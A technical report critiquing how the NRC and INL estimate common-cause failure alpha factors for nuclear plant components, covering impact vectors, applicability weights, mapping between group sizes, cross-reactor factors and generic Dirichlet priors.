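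*Methods for Estimating Parameters of the Common Cause Failure Model* (2024) proposes a more radical approach, which describes uncertain events without the impact vector's subjective probabilities for the number of failed components. Suppose an analyst records only that an event disabled either two or three pumps. The probability of that observation is α₂ + α₃, and the analyst can find the values that best fit both it and the clear events. If the clear events include three double failures and one triple failure, the best fit divides the unclear event in the same ratio, 0.75 to 0.25. This division comes from data, but it ignores whatever the event report contained about the third pump. If there are no clear events, the data don't determine a ratio.

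Carrying the hypotheses does not help if the weights are wrong. The manual defines 0.5 by what a component could still do, not by how often such components have been found to fail. If components rated 0.1 fail three times in ten, the rating understates the chance of failure in every such event. Adding more events will not average this error out, and the calculated range will be too narrow however carefully the analyst combines the histories.

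### How far coders can disagree

Each vector reflects only the ratings on which the two analysts finally agreed, so the review process hides most of the direct evidence of how analysts' ratings differ. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder acknowledge that analysts could make different assumptions about what the components had to do, but in describing the review they give no figures for how often this happens or how large the differences are.

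Analysts can calculate from the scales how much a disagreement would matter. For two components, F₂ is the product of four ratings. If one analyst rates everything 1.0 and another rates everything 0.5, one step lower on each scale, the first counts a full joint failure and the second counts a sixteenth of one. A dispute over a single rating changes F₂ by a factor of two if the choice is between 1.0 and 0.5, and by a factor of five if it is between 0.5 and 0.1. In the NRC's example of the two binding check valves, the recommended shared-cause value was 0.5. An analyst who believed the plant's two explanations would have chosen 0.1, and one who blamed the repair instructions for both faults would have chosen 1.0, so their joint counts would differ by a factor of ten.

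The international exchange splits the judgment into two steps. The coder describes each component's condition in words, and these descriptions form a component impairment vector. The Nordic compilers then convert that vector into an impact vector, whichever model they plan to use. The coder only has to judge each component's condition, and the compilers can apply the same conversion to every country's events.

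The difference is smaller in practice than it appears. INL's numbers also stand for verbal definitions, so an analyst who thinks 0.5 is too high for partial ability could replace it throughout the American data too. But the exchange has four categories and INL has five, and a pump that was inoperable only on paper does not clearly fit any of the four. If an international coder called two such pumps incipient, and the compilers assigned that category 0.1, the pair would count as 0.01 of a joint failure. INL's value of 0.01 for each pump would give 0.0001. A pooled estimate would hardly change, but a comparison of weak events across the two collections would mean little.

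Defenders of the American system can point out that its judgments are traceable. Because the values (1.45, 0.025) come from fixed scales, a critic can find the rating that looks wrong, change it and recalculate the estimate. If an analyst had simply written the values down, others would have nothing to check. The NRC's software lets analysts adjust the ratings for a particular plant. The second analyst's review should also catch careless coding, and the scales prevent pointless arguments over whether a value should be 0.30 or 0.35.

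This is a good defence against the charge that the numbers are arbitrary, but it does less to show that they are accurate. Two analysts trained on the same manual are likely to make the same mistake about a borderline case, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rating is right. A better test would be to have separate teams code the same reports without conferring, and to publish the ratings they gave before settling their differences. Analysts could then measure the spread in α₂ between the teams and add it to the statistical range.

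## Transferring an event to another plant

An impact vector describes what happened at the plant that reported the event. An analyst may need to make two adjustments before using the vector to estimate alpha factors for another plant (the target plant), which may be less exposed to the cause and may have a component group of a different size.

### Applicability weights

In NUREG/CR-5485, Mosleh and colleagues tell the analyst to compare the plant where the event occurred with the target plant and multiply the impact vector by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means the event could have happened just as easily at the target plant, and 0 means it could not have happened there. The comparison covers the coupling factor as well as the cause. If only one of the target plant's two pumps contains the faulty part, the cause is present but cannot make both pumps fail.

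At Millstone 3, two pumps shut down because a brief drop in inlet pressure set off a protective trip. The event's vector is (0.5, 0.25). If the pumps at a target plant have the same trip, but with a time delay that would prevent it in about half of such drops, the analyst might choose a weight of 0.5, which gives (0.25, 0.125). If the pumps have no such trip, the weight could be 0, and the event would not count toward the estimate.

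A weight of 0 is hard to justify, though. Millstone removed the trip afterwards, so by the same reasoning the event would get a weight of 0 at Millstone itself. Plants usually fix the faults they report, so an analyst who asks only whether the identical fault could recur can discard most of the record, even though new faults keep appearing. The Millstone event is also evidence that a plant can have a design error in both its pumps without knowing it, and few plants can rule that out. The right weight depends on how broadly the analyst describes the cause.

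This gives analysts a lot of room to discount inconvenient events. Even honest weighting will tend to push estimates down, because analysts can list a plant's known defences but not its undiscovered weaknesses, and because the weight cannot go above 1. A plant with better maintenance than the reporting plant therefore gets a lower count, but a plant with worse maintenance gets no increase.

The estimate falls further if the analyst reduces the weight of only the joint failures. In the earlier record of 984 single and 16 joint failures, giving the joint failures an average weight of 0.5 and the single failures full weight lowers α₂ from 0.016 to 0.008. If the target plant is equally well protected against both kinds of failure, they should have the same weight, and α₂ should stay at 0.016. An analyst can at least recalculate with every weight set to 1 to see how much these judgments affect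 the result.

### Choosing the component group

To adjust for group size, the analyst must know which of the target plant's components form the group. Under the American standard for risk assessments, analysts judge this by coupling factors such as design and maintenance. But according to the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* (2025), there is no guidance on how to use these factors to decide, for example, whether two otherwise similar generators from different manufacturers belong in the same group.

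The people who build the NRC's own plant models sometimes put one component in several overlapping groups to avoid understating the risk. At one site with two reactors and five diesel generators, each reactor's model has seven such groups for every type of failure. The overlap can cause the same joint failure to be counted more than once.

The NRC now proposes a simpler rule, which puts redundant components in one group if the analyst uses the same data for their individual failure rates, and normally in separate groups otherwise. Under this rule, each of those models would have a single group of the reactor's own generators and a backup that can supply either reactor. The rule fits the alpha factor model's assumption that every component in a group has the same Q_T.

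The rule can still overstate or understate the link between components. Analysts pool failure data from several makes of emergency diesel generator, so the rule can group quite different designs and overstate their link. It also separates emergency generators from a backup of another type, which can understate the link because the same crew may maintain both in similar conditions. The NRC acknowledges both problems and recommends treating them as uncertainties.

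Auxiliary feedwater pumps are a harder case. The Millstone analysts left the turbine-driven pump out of the group, and the new guidance also advises against modeling joint failures of pumps with different drivers. Yet in 1998, packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at one American plant. The NRC found no similar event in the data for 2006–2020 and judged that the uncertainty added by modeling such failures would outweigh the benefit. Leaving them out is defensible with so little data, but it assumes that the turbine-driven pump is fully independent of the others, which the 1998 event contradicts.

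### Mapping down to a smaller group

Mapping converts an event seen in a group of one size into the counts expected in a group of another size. Mapping to a smaller group only requires counting. Suppose pumps A and B failed in a group of four, and the target plant has two pumps. The target pair could equally correspond to any of the six pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Both pumps failed in one of these pairs, exactly one failed in four, and neither failed in one, so the probabilities of two, one and zero failures at the target plant are 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6.

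In general, if k of m components failed, the probability that j of them are in a chosen subset of size l is:

C(k, j) × C(m−k, l−j) / C(m, l)

The event's vector changes from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0.667, 0.167). The entries add up to less than one because a plant with only pumps C and D would have had no failures. A complete event stays complete, because if all four pumps failed, both pumps in any pair failed.

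The method treats the components as interchangeable, so its answer can be misleading for a particular layout. Suppose the four pumps were in two rooms, two in each, and humid air disabled both pumps in one room. A target pair in a single room would lose both pumps or neither, each with probability 1/2. A target pair with one pump in each room would lose exactly one. The 1/6 probability of losing both is an average over all six possible pairs and is not correct for any of them.

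The analyst also has to convert single failures. Two pumps should have half as many independent failures as four, so they multiply the count by the ratio of the group sizes. But the NRC's reliability data do not include the group size for single failures. INL instead uses the average group size of the common-cause events, which Ma, Atwood and Schroeder say usually differs from the right average.

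The error can be large. In the 1995–2005 data, the average group size was 6.41, which gave 2,023 single failures for groups of two and an α₂ of 0.0175. If the true average had been 4, there would have been about 3,240 single failures, and α₂ would have been 0.011. The true average may well be lower than INL's. A shared cause has more chances to disable at least two components in a large group, so large groups are probably overrepresented among common-cause events. If the true average is lower, the published alpha factors are too high.

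### Mapping up to a larger group

If both pumps failed in a group of two, analysts can't tell from the record whether a third or fourth would have failed too. They estimate this with the binomial failure rate model. In this model, a shared cause acts as a shock to the whole group, and each component then fails independently with probability ρ, the mapping-up factor.

Suppose the target plant has four pumps, A to D, and the event disabled A and B. C and D each fail with probability ρ. Neither fails with probability (1−ρ)², exactly one fails with probability 2ρ(1−ρ), and both fail with probability ρ².

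| Pumps lost in the group of four | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.85 | Lethal shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Three | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0 |
| Four | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.7225 | 1 |

The analyst maps a lethal shock directly, so one loss of both pumps at a two-pump plant becomes one loss of all four at a four-pump plant. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the event is classified as a lethal shock. This is hardest to judge for pairs, because either kind of shock can leave both pumps failed. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder found only three events coded as lethal shocks in the data for 1997–2015. For its generic priors, INL fits a curve to the complete events instead of mapping them, and does not separate out the lethal shocks.

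### Shocks that a pair would not reveal

The table omits shocks that would disable C and D but neither A nor B, because a plant with only A and B would have recorded no event. Exactly two of four pumps can fail in six equally likely ways, five of which include A or B. To correct for the omission, Ma, Atwood and Schroeder multiply the expected number of double failures by 6/5. At ρ = 0.5, this raises it from 0.25 to 0.30.

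A shock may also have disabled only one pump of the pair. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of shocks that disabled one and both pumps in a pair, and N₁ to N₄ the expected numbers in a group of four. Then:

N₁ = 2(1−ρ)² × n₁

N₂ = (12/5) × ρ(1−ρ) × n₁ + (6/5) × (1−ρ)² × n₂

N₃ = ρ² × n₁ + 2ρ(1−ρ) × n₂

N₄ = ρ² × n₂

With ρ = 0.5, the Millstone vector of (0.5, 0.25) becomes (0.25, 0.375, 0.25, 0.0625). The NRC's impact vector formula gives the same vector for four pumps that each have a degradation value of 0.5.

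The formula for N₂ in NUREG/CR-5485 has 5/2 and 1 in place of 12/5 and 6/5, which Ma, Atwood and Schroeder believe is an error. The difference is small in practice, and the two versions give the same N₂ whenever n₁ and n₂ are in the proportion the model predicts, as they are for Millstone.

Missing single failures cause a larger error. At ρ = 0.5, a shock to a pair of pumps has a 25% chance of disabling both, a 50% chance of disabling only one, and a 25% chance of disabling neither. One double failure therefore suggests about four shocks, two of which disabled a single pump. INL's analysts generally cannot tell these single failures from independent ones, so they do not count them in n₁.

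Four shocks to a group of four pumps would produce on average 1.5 double failures, 1 triple failure and 0.25 quadruple failures. If the analyst maps only the recorded double failure, the formulas give 0.30, 0.50 and 0.25. The quadruple figure is right, but the triple figure is half what it should be and the double figure is a fifth. The 6/5 correction makes up very little of the shortfall.

### Estimating ρ

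The NRC's 2007 manual gives a formula for ρ, where fᵢ is the i-th entry of the impact vector:

ρ = Σ i(i−1)fᵢ / [(m−1) × Σ i × fᵢ], summed over i from 1 to m

For Millstone, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. But if both pumps of a pair certainly failed, the formula gives 1, which would treat every such event as a lethal shock. The NRC therefore capped the estimate at 0.85, so these events get 0.85.

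INL's 2003 parameter update reduced the maximum from 0.85 to 0.50 after an analysis found the higher value very conservative. The 2007 manual still gives 0.85, but according to Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, analysts have used 0.50 since the update. For an event in which both pumps of a pair certainly failed, the change cuts the expected number of quadruple failures from 0.72 to 0.25.

INL normally records a common-cause event only if at least two components were affected, so a clear event in a pair always has two failures, whatever the value of ρ. Even a better formula could not estimate ρ from such pairs, just as no formula could estimate how often a coin lands heads from a record that keeps only the pairs of tosses in which both were heads.

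Groups of three or more do contain information, because the number of failures can vary. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder propose two ways to use it, and both exclude single failures and lethal shocks. Maximum likelihood starts from the probability that a shock disables exactly k components, given that it disables at least two:

C(m, k) × ρᵏ × (1−ρ)^(m−k) / [1 − (1−ρ)^m − mρ(1−ρ)^(m−1)]

The analyst multiplies these probabilities over all the recorded events and finds the ρ that makes the product largest. The method of moments instead matches an average from the data to its expected value, which gives this equation for groups of size m:

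Σ k(k−1)nₖ / [(m−1) × Σ k × nₖ] = ρ / [1 − (1−ρ)^(m−1)], summed over k from 2 to m

The left side has the same form as the manual's formula. The denominator on the right corrects for the missing single failures.

Four of the twelve example events from the NRC's database occurred in groups of four components. Three were double failures and one was a loss of all four. If all the shocks were non-lethal, the left side of the equation is 18/30, or 0.6, and the method of moments gives a ρ of 0.54, while maximum likelihood gives 0.47. Without the correction for single failures, the estimate would be 0.60. The probability that two further pumps both fail is ρ², which ranges from 0.22 to 0.36 depending on the method.

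Both proposed estimates depend on the one event in which all four components failed. Without it, the record contains only double failures, and both estimates fall to zero. Maximum likelihood can combine data from groups of every size, while the method of moments gives a separate ρ for each size, with no obvious best way to merge them. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder tested their approach on pump data but left open whether INL should adopt it. They also did not work out how to calculate the uncertainty in ρ when the data are impact vectors instead of definite counts.

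### Objections to mapping up

Paul Kvam published an alternative in *Technometrics* in 1996. As Ma, Atwood and Schroeder describe it, he estimates ρ by the method of moments from the counts for each group size, including single failures caused by shocks, and then combines the results. Once analysts have ρ and the number of shocks, they can calculate the expected failures in a group of any size without mapping individual events, which would avoid the undercount of double and triple failures. However, Kvam assumes that analysts can tell which single failures came from a shock, and INL's data do not usually allow that.

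Vaurio raised doubts about mapping in 1999, and INL's analysts have worried that it adds too many "pseudo" common-cause events to the data. A double failure in a pair contributes to the estimates for groups of every larger size, although nobody has observed a larger group fail. If the analyst treats the mapped counts as ordinary data, the uncertainty range will be too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in ρ.

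Because the model assumes a single ρ, it can also underestimate the chance of losing a whole group. Suppose half of all shocks are mild, with ρ at 0.1, and half are severe, with ρ at 0.9. Using the average ρ of 0.5 gives a 25% chance that two further pumps both fail. But a mild shock disables both pumps of a pair only 1% of the time, and a severe one 81% of the time. If both have failed, the shock was almost certainly severe, and the chance that the next two also fail is about 80%. NUREG/CR-5485 allows a different ρ for each event, but with the maximum of 0.50, an analyst can't use the high value that a severe shock needs.

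The Nordic data on diesel generators suggest that this may be a real problem. In those data, losing all four generators in a group is slightly more common than losing exactly three. With ρ at 0.5, the model predicts that losing exactly three is four times as common as losing all four. It predicts equal rates only when ρ reaches 0.8. A few lethal shocks could also explain the pattern, and the Nordic rates are very uncertain. Still, 0.50 looks low as a maximum for generators, even if 0.85 was too high for American components in general.

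### Failures that reach a neighboring reactor

Many sites have two reactors, and at some of them one reactor can draw power from the other's diesel generators. A risk model that treats the other reactor's generators as independent overstates the value of this backup. Some NRC models therefore put both reactors' generators in one group and use the alpha factors for redundant components at a single reactor. This grouping has dominated the results of some NRC assessments of plant faults.

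To see how strongly failures at neighboring reactors are linked, NRC staff searched 341 common-cause events in the agency's database, from 1989 to 2021, for similar failures close together in time at neighboring reactors. They found 10 incidents that had affected both reactors. Six involved strainers, which keep debris out of the cooling water. Ice or marine life can block the strainers of both reactors at once.

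| Component and type of failure | Common-cause events | Cross-reactor incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Strainers, plugged | 44 | 4 |
| Strainers, failed to operate | 25 | 1 |
| Relief valves, failed to open | 24 | 1 |
| High-pressure injection pumps, failed to run | 17 | 1 |
| Emergency diesel generators, failed to run | 10 | 1 |
| Battery chargers, failed to operate | 9 | 1 |
| Service water pumps, failed to run | 8 | 1 |
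| Strainers, bypassed | 5 | 2 |

The NRC based an interim factor of 0.1 on these counts. For a group that spans two reactors, the analyst multiplies every alpha factor except α₁ by 0.1, then raises α₁ so that the factors still sum to one. For four diesel generators at a two-reactor site, this reduces the probability that all four fail to run from 46 to 4.6 in a million. For battery chargers and bypassed strainers, the NRC advises a factor of 0.2 or more.

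The counts support a weaker link between reactors, but they do not establish a factor as low as 0.1. The figure for diesel generators comes from one incident in ten events, and a 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The database also has a separate entry for each reactor, so the one incident probably accounts for two of the ten events. If so, the neighboring reactor also had a joint generator failure in two of the ten events, which would suggest a factor of 0.2. Some of the other events may have happened at single-reactor sites, where no neighbor could fail, and leaving them out would raise the proportion again.

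The search also misses some kinds of incident. If one generator fails at each of two reactors for the same reason, the database contains two single failures and no common-cause event. The NRC acknowledges this and recommends that analysts test how much their results depend on the factor.

INL's planned study is meant to replace the interim factor with estimated parameters for diesel generators, service water pumps and the strainers in both cooling water systems. The NRC expected it to be finished by the end of 2025. Because events are so few, INL will probably calculate the parameters directly from the failure data instead of updating a prior. The new parameter for diesel generators will be based on the same single event from April 2003 unless the fuller search finds more. In that event, extreme environmental conditions disabled generators at both reactors of one site. The NRC excludes it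 from its ordinary parameter estimates because the cause was external.

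## Building a generic prior from pooled events

For component groups at a single reactor, INL starts from a generic prior, a probability distribution for alpha factors built from pooled industry events. INL's corrected record contains no failures to start for the turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps, so their α₂ of 0.0205 is the mean of this prior.

Most component types have some data, but often so little that one joint failure among about 50 events would move the estimate of α₂ from zero to 0.02. Across the industry, about 2% of failure events in pairs of components are joint failures. An analyst who knows this has good reason to distrust an estimate of zero and can use the prior to include that knowledge in the estimate.

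### Reading the prior as imaginary events

Suppose a component group of size m has had N failure events, and each event independently involves exactly k components with probability αₖ. The probability of the observed counts is the multinomial likelihood:

P(n₁, …, nₘ) = N! / (n₁! × … × nₘ!) × α₁^n₁ × … × αₘ^nₘ

The alpha factors that make this probability largest are nₖ/N, the ratio analysts would use if they had plenty of data. For the prior they use a Dirichlet distribution, whose density has the same shape:

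density ∝ α₁^(a₁−1) × … × αₘ^(aₘ−1)

Multiplying the two expressions adds each nₖ to the matching aₖ, so the analyst can read aₖ as the number of imaginary earlier events in which k components failed. If A is the sum of all the aₖ, the prior mean of αₖ is aₖ/A. On its own, αₖ follows a beta distribution with parameters aₖ and A − aₖ. With a smaller A, the distribution is wider and real data outweigh it sooner.

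In *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, Ma, Atwood and Schroeder built the latest generic prior from events in 1997–2015. For pairs, a₁ is 22.41 and a₂ is 0.47, so the prior carries as much weight as about 23 imaginary failures, 0.47 of them joint. The mean of α₂ is 0.0205, and the middle 90% of its distribution runs from about 0.00006 to 0.08. For groups of four, the parameters are 90.7, 1.26, 0.40 and 0.23, equivalent to about 93 imaginary failures.

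### How wide the prior should be

After conversion to groups of two, the pool contained about 3,042 failure events, including 62 joint ones. The prior carries the weight of only 23 failures, so each pooled event counts for less than a hundredth of an event from the component type under study. Counting the pooled events at full weight would give a 90% range of roughly 0.016 to 0.025.

Apart from the doubts about coding and mapping, that narrow range would be reasonable for the industry average, but it would be wrong for a particular type of component, because types differ. Testing schemes differ too. In the 2018 conference version of the study, Ma, Schroeder and Smith point out that valves tested together and valves tested in turn have different alpha factors, so mixing them gives the right value for neither. The prior has to be wide enough to cover these differences.

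NUREG/CR-5485 describes several ways to choose a generic prior. Hierarchical Bayes treats the alpha factors of individual plants as draws from one distribution and estimates that distribution's spread from how much the plants' records differ. This measures the variation between plants directly, but most combinations of plant, component and failure type have no joint failure on record, so there is little data to measure it with.

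The constrained noninformative prior needs only a mean. The analyst estimates the mean alpha factor from the pooled events, then chooses the distribution with that mean that expresses the most uncertainty. This prior is usually wider than the hierarchical prior.

Pooling by mapping addresses a different problem, which is that any one group size has too few events. The analyst maps every event in the database to the group size of interest, calculates the mean alpha factors and applies the constrained noninformative method to each. Mosleh and colleagues used this approach in NUREG/CR-5485, and INL has since used a modified version.

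The method is simple, but it makes the width of the prior almost independent of the amount of data. When the mean is small, the first parameter of the beta distribution is always just below 0.5. In a 2010 white paper on the construction, a pool of 2,167 failure events for pairs gave 0.473, and the newer pool of 3,042 gives 0.469. Only because its mean α₂ was higher, the larger pool produced a weaker prior, worth 23 imaginary failures compared with 27 for the smaller pool.

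In larger groups, each alpha factor needs its own number of imaginary events, but a Dirichlet distribution can have only one total. The published parameters use the geometric mean of the separate totals. In groups of three, α₂ alone would need about 33 imaginary events and α₃ about 105, so the published prior has a total of 59.

Rare failures therefore make the prior stronger. It is equivalent to 93 imaginary failures for groups of four, 396 for groups of eight and 1,652 for groups of sixteen, even though we know no more about groups of sixteen than about pairs. The distribution for the loss of an entire large group is also badly skewed. For groups of eight, the mean of α₈ is about 240 in a million but the median is about one in a million, so an analyst who uses the mean is relying mostly on the upper tail.

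### The seven steps with the 1997–2015 data

The pool contains 268 common-cause events, 56 of them complete, and about 7,493 effective independent failures. It leaves out setpoint failures, in which a device such as a relief valve acts at the wrong pressure. This exclusion may explain why the pool has fewer common-cause events than the 348 that Ma and colleagues count for 1997–2011 alone.

INL follows the seven steps of the 2010 white paper:

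1. Count the partial and complete events in each group size. Pairs had 27 partial and 34 complete events.
2. Map the partial events from every group size to the size of interest, and scale the independent failures to match. For pairs, this gives 115.6 events with one failure, 31.2 with two, and 2,864.6 independent failures.
3. Fit a curve to the share of common-cause events that were complete in each group size. The curve gives 51% for pairs.
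4. Multiply that share by the number of common-cause events in the group size, and add the result to the mapped count. For pairs, 51% of 61 is 31.1, so n₂ is 62.3.
5. Divide by the total number of failure events to get the mean alpha factors. For pairs, α₂ is 62.3 / 3,042.5, or 0.0205.
6. Enter the counts into INL's program CalcPrior, which calculates the parameters of the beta distributions.
7. Check that the means of these distributions match the means from the fifth step.

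Much of the evidence about pairs comes from larger groups. Each of the 27 partial events in pairs involves some doubt and counts as at most half a joint failure, so together they contribute at most 13.5. At least 17.7 of the 31.2 mapped joint failures must therefore have come from larger groups.

### Why INL smooths the complete events

Mapping the complete events as well would add many joint failures that no plant experienced. All 22 complete events in groups of three or more would also count as complete failures of pairs. For groups of three, mapping would add 27 events to the 12 that plants reported. The 10 complete events from larger groups would count in full, and the 34 from pairs would count as 17, with a mapping-up factor ρ of 0.5. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder think this is probably why the white paper's method fits a curve instead, but they found no record of the reason.

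| Group size | Partial events | Complete events | Share complete | Share on fitted curve | Complete events after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 34 | 56% | 51% | 31.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 12 | 31% | 30% | 11.8 |
| 4 | 61 | 2 | 3% | 17% | 10.8 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 11% | 0.8 |
| 6 | 30 | 5 | 14% | 9% | 3.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 8% | 0.2 |
| 8 | 30 | 2 | 6% | 7% | 2.4 |
| 11–16 | 27 | 1 | 4% | 7% | 2.0 |
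| All | 212 | 56 | 21% | | 62.1 |

Smoothing helps because the raw counts are too erratic to use directly. No group of five or seven components had a complete event, but one could still occur. A curve fitted across group sizes uses data from neighboring sizes to estimate each one, and it gives every size a value above zero.

However, the curve fits groups of four badly. Only 2 of their 63 events were complete, and the curve replaces that count with 10.8, or 17%. If the true share were 17%, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be below one in a thousand. Many safety systems have four trains, so the poor fit matters. The table below compares the possible treatments, again with ρ at 0.5 for mapping.

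| Treatment of complete events | Complete events, pairs | Mean α₂, pairs | Complete events, fours | Mean α₄, fours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only those observed in that size | 34 | 0.021 | 2 | 0.0010 |
| Smooth with INL's curve | 31.1 | 0.0205 | 10.8 | 0.0025 |
| Map from all sizes | 56 | 0.028 | 24.5 | 0.0048 |

The choice matters little for pairs, but for groups of four the highest α₄ is almost five times the lowest. None of the three options is clearly right. Mapping down is the least controversial part of the mapping method, since the loss of four pumps includes the loss of any two of them. Leaving it out creates a mismatch, because the independent failures in the denominator come from groups of every size, while the complete events in the numerator come only from groups of the size in question. This suggests that 0.0205 is too low for pairs. But scaling the independent failures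 depends on INL's average group size, which is probably too high and would bias α₂ in the opposite direction.

The regression also did not treat the three lethal shocks separately, all of which occurred in pairs. A lethal shock would disable a group of any size, so Ma, Atwood and Schroeder say the analyst should remove these events before fitting the curve, then add all three to the count of complete failures in every group size. They did not do this for the published prior. The omission hardly affects the prior for pairs. Adding the three failures would raise α₄ by about a fifth in groups of four, roughly double α₈ in groups of eight, and nearly quadruple α₁₆ in groups of sixteen. The prior for large groups therefore depends on how INL's analysts coded the shock type of three events in pairs.

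### How far the priors have moved

INL and the NRC have produced six versions of the generic prior. The table lists the mean probability that a failure event disables the whole group, for three group sizes.

| Version | Data | α₂, pairs | α₄, fours | α₈, eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUREG/CR-5485 | 1980–1995 | 0.0470 | 0.0186 | 0.00906 |
| 2003 update | 1985–2003 | 0.0309 | 0.00372 | 0.000138 |
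| 2005 update | 1991–2005 | 0.0406 | 0.00464 | 0.000146 |
| 2007 update | 1991–2007 | 0.0257 | 0.00298 | 0.000125 |
| 2010 white paper | 1995–2005 | 0.0175 | 0.00381 | 0.000188 |
| 2021 report | 1997–2015 | 0.0205 | 0.00250 | 0.000239 |

Between the first version and the 2007 one, α₈ fell by a factor of more than 70, with almost all of the drop in the 2003 update. The new data can't explain this drop, since the two periods share eleven years and α₂, for pairs, fell by only a third.

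A better explanation is that INL lowered the maximum value of ρ from 0.85 to 0.50 in the same update. A double failure in a pair counts as ρ⁶ of a complete failure in a group of eight, because six more components would have to fail. That fraction is 0.38 when ρ is 0.85 and 0.016 when ρ is 0.50, about 24 times smaller. In a group of four, only two more components would have to fail, so the change reduces the count by a factor of 2.9. The published values fit this pattern, since α₄ fell by a factor of 5 and α₈ by a factor of 66. These drops are somewhat larger than the two effects together would produce, so INL may have changed something else too, perhaps by starting to treat complete events separately. Either way, the risk of losing a large group appeared to fall by 98% mainly because analysts had changed an assumption.

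The values for pairs don't depend on mapping up, and they have stayed within a factor of 2.7. The number of events has declined steadily, but the mean for pairs rose between the 2003 and 2005 updates and again between the white paper and the latest version. The latest prior for pairs is wide enough to cover this history, since its 90% range includes all six means, but the one for groups of eight is too narrow to cover its own. Under the latest prior, the chance that α₈ is as high as 0.00906, the official mean in 1998, is less than one in a thousand.

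### Gaps in the documentation

The NRC and INL had published priors for about twenty years before the procedure for building them first appeared in the 2018 conference paper. NUREG/CR-5485 describes the approach briefly. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder could find no better account than the 2010 white paper, and INL gave the first version of their own report only to the NRC.

From the 2007 update through the 2015 one, the reports printed the 2007 prior, but the program that calculates the alpha factors kept using the 2005 version, which was stored in it as a fixed table. The 2005 prior has a mean α₂ for pairs of 0.0406, compared with 0.0257 in the printed one. A reader who tried to reproduce an estimate from the printed prior would have got a different answer, most noticeably for component types with little data. Using the older prior tended to overstate the risk.

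The third fault concerns the white paper's curve for complete events, which Ma, Atwood and Schroeder could not reproduce in MATLAB. They tried the standard logit function, ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + bm, where P is the share of complete events in groups of size m, but neither it nor any other predefined function gave the published values.

The white paper's figures nevertheless look like an ordinary logistic regression in which the log odds fall by 0.49 with each additional component. A maximum likelihood fit of this function must also reproduce two totals from the data, and the white paper's figures do. The fitted complete events add up to 32.0, the number observed, and when each event is weighted by its group size, the fitted and observed totals are both 91.0. The error may therefore be in the attempt to reproduce the curve rather than in the white paper.

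The replacement curve has a problem of its own. The 2021 report gives its equation as:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b(1 − e^(−m))

But the fitted shares in the report follow this equation only if the logarithm is removed. They then match P / (1 − P) = 0.077 + 7.137e^(−m) almost exactly. The smoothed counts also add up to 62.1 complete events, although plants reported 56.

A maximum likelihood fit of the equation as printed would give about 6 complete events in groups of four instead of 10.8, and would reduce α₄ from 0.0025 to about 0.0017. The white paper's function would give about 13 events. The discrepancy makes little difference for pairs, where all three versions give an α₂ between 0.019 and 0.022. In groups of eight, the white paper's function would cut the smoothed count from 2.4 to about 0.9 and roughly halve α₈. The apparent rise in α₈ since 2007 may therefore come from the new curve.

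### Using the same events twice

The latest prior uses data from 1997 to 2015, and INL's latest parameter estimates combine it with data from 2006 to 2020. Events from 2006 to 2015 are therefore counted twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood. Under Bayes' rule, the prior should reflect only what the analyst knew before seeing the data. Counting the same events twice makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

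Using the same events twice causes little error in groups of two because the prior is so weak. Each pooled event has about 1/133 of its normal weight in that prior, so the second use adds less than 1%. It adds about 3% in groups of eight and 7% in groups of sixteen. The overlap would have been a serious fault if INL had used the pooled counts at full weight.

Using a component type's events in both the prior and the update matters more when that type supplies a large part of the pool. Its events then help set the prior mean, so its own data will appear to confirm that mean. An analyst could avoid this by leaving each component type out of the pool when building its prior, but would then need a separate prior for each type. A full hierarchical analysis would also avoid it, because it estimates the industry distribution and the individual values together and uses each event once.

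INL could instead keep the years separate and build the prior only from events before 2006. The prior would then depend entirely on older plant conditions, which INL has repeatedly chosen later starting dates to avoid. The present pool already relies heavily on older events, since more than two-thirds of the common-cause events from 1997 to 2016 happened before 2007, by Ma and colleagues' count. These events don't necessarily bias the alpha factors, because single failures may have declined too, but including them in the prior brings back years that INL has dropped from the likelihood.

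The next update will use data from 2011 to 2025, so a prior that shares no data with it would have to use only events through 2010. The years after 2010 have too few events to form a separate pool. Ma and colleagues count only 57 for 2012–2020, of which 7 were complete.

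## Updating the prior with few events or none

Once analysts have a prior, they can update it for one type of component by addition alone. How much the prior still matters depends on how many failures that type has had.

### A pump with plenty of data

*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* includes a worked update for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, using American data from 1997 to 2015. For pairs of pumps, the data include 442.91 independent failures, and the common-cause events add n₁ = 12.262 and n₂ = 7.2523. The total is 462.42 events, so the raw α₂ is 7.2523 / 462.42, or 0.0157.

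The example uses the 2005 prior, which was still in INL's software. Its beta distribution for α₂ has parameters 0.43452 and 10.246, equivalent to 10.7 imaginary failures, 0.43 of them joint. The analyst adds the joint failures to the first parameter and the single ones to the second:

0.43452 + 7.2523 = 7.687

10.246 + 442.91 + 12.262 = 465.418

The posterior mean is 7.687 / (7.687 + 465.418), or 0.0162. With the prior from the 2010 white paper, whose parameters are 0.4732 and 26.61, the same calculation gives 0.0158. The prior means, 0.0407 and 0.0175, differ by more than a factor of two, but the posterior means differ by only 3% because the data include 462 failures and the priors have the weight of only 11 and 27.

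The choice of years matters more than the choice of prior here. For the same pumps, Ma and colleagues give an α₂ of 0.0107, about a third lower, from INL's 2006–2020 update.

### Taking the data away

Few component types have a record like this one. The table shows the same two priors updated with 20 single failures and no joint failures, and then with no data.

| Record for pairs | Prior | Mean α₂ | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
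|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 failures, 7.25 joint | 2005 | 0.0162 | 0.0080 | 0.027 |
| 462 failures, 7.25 joint | 2010 | 0.0158 | 0.0078 | 0.026 |
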